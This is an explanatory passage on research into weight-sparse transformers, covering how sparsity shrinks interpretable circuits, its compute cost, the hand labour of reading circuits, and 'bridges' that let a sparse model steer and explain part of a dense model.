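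The 16-fold reduction in circuit size came from the sparse weights rather than the narrow domain, since the dense models in the comparison had also trained on Python. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. But those sparse models had trained on code or simple stories, so the effect of the domain remains unknown. Measuring it would require equally sparse models trained on general text.

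For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero also makes a model's predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

Sparse models still take human labour to interpret. The team examined three circuits by hand and spent about a day on each. At nine edges a day, one researcher would need over a million days to examine a model with 10 million nonzero weights. Many edges would be similar or unimportant, but a complete account would still require automation.

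Gao and colleagues suggest a use of the method that would take fewer resources and keep the large model general. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. They propose training such a sparse model only on a narrow, important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, so that researchers would need to understand only that part of the dense model's behaviour.
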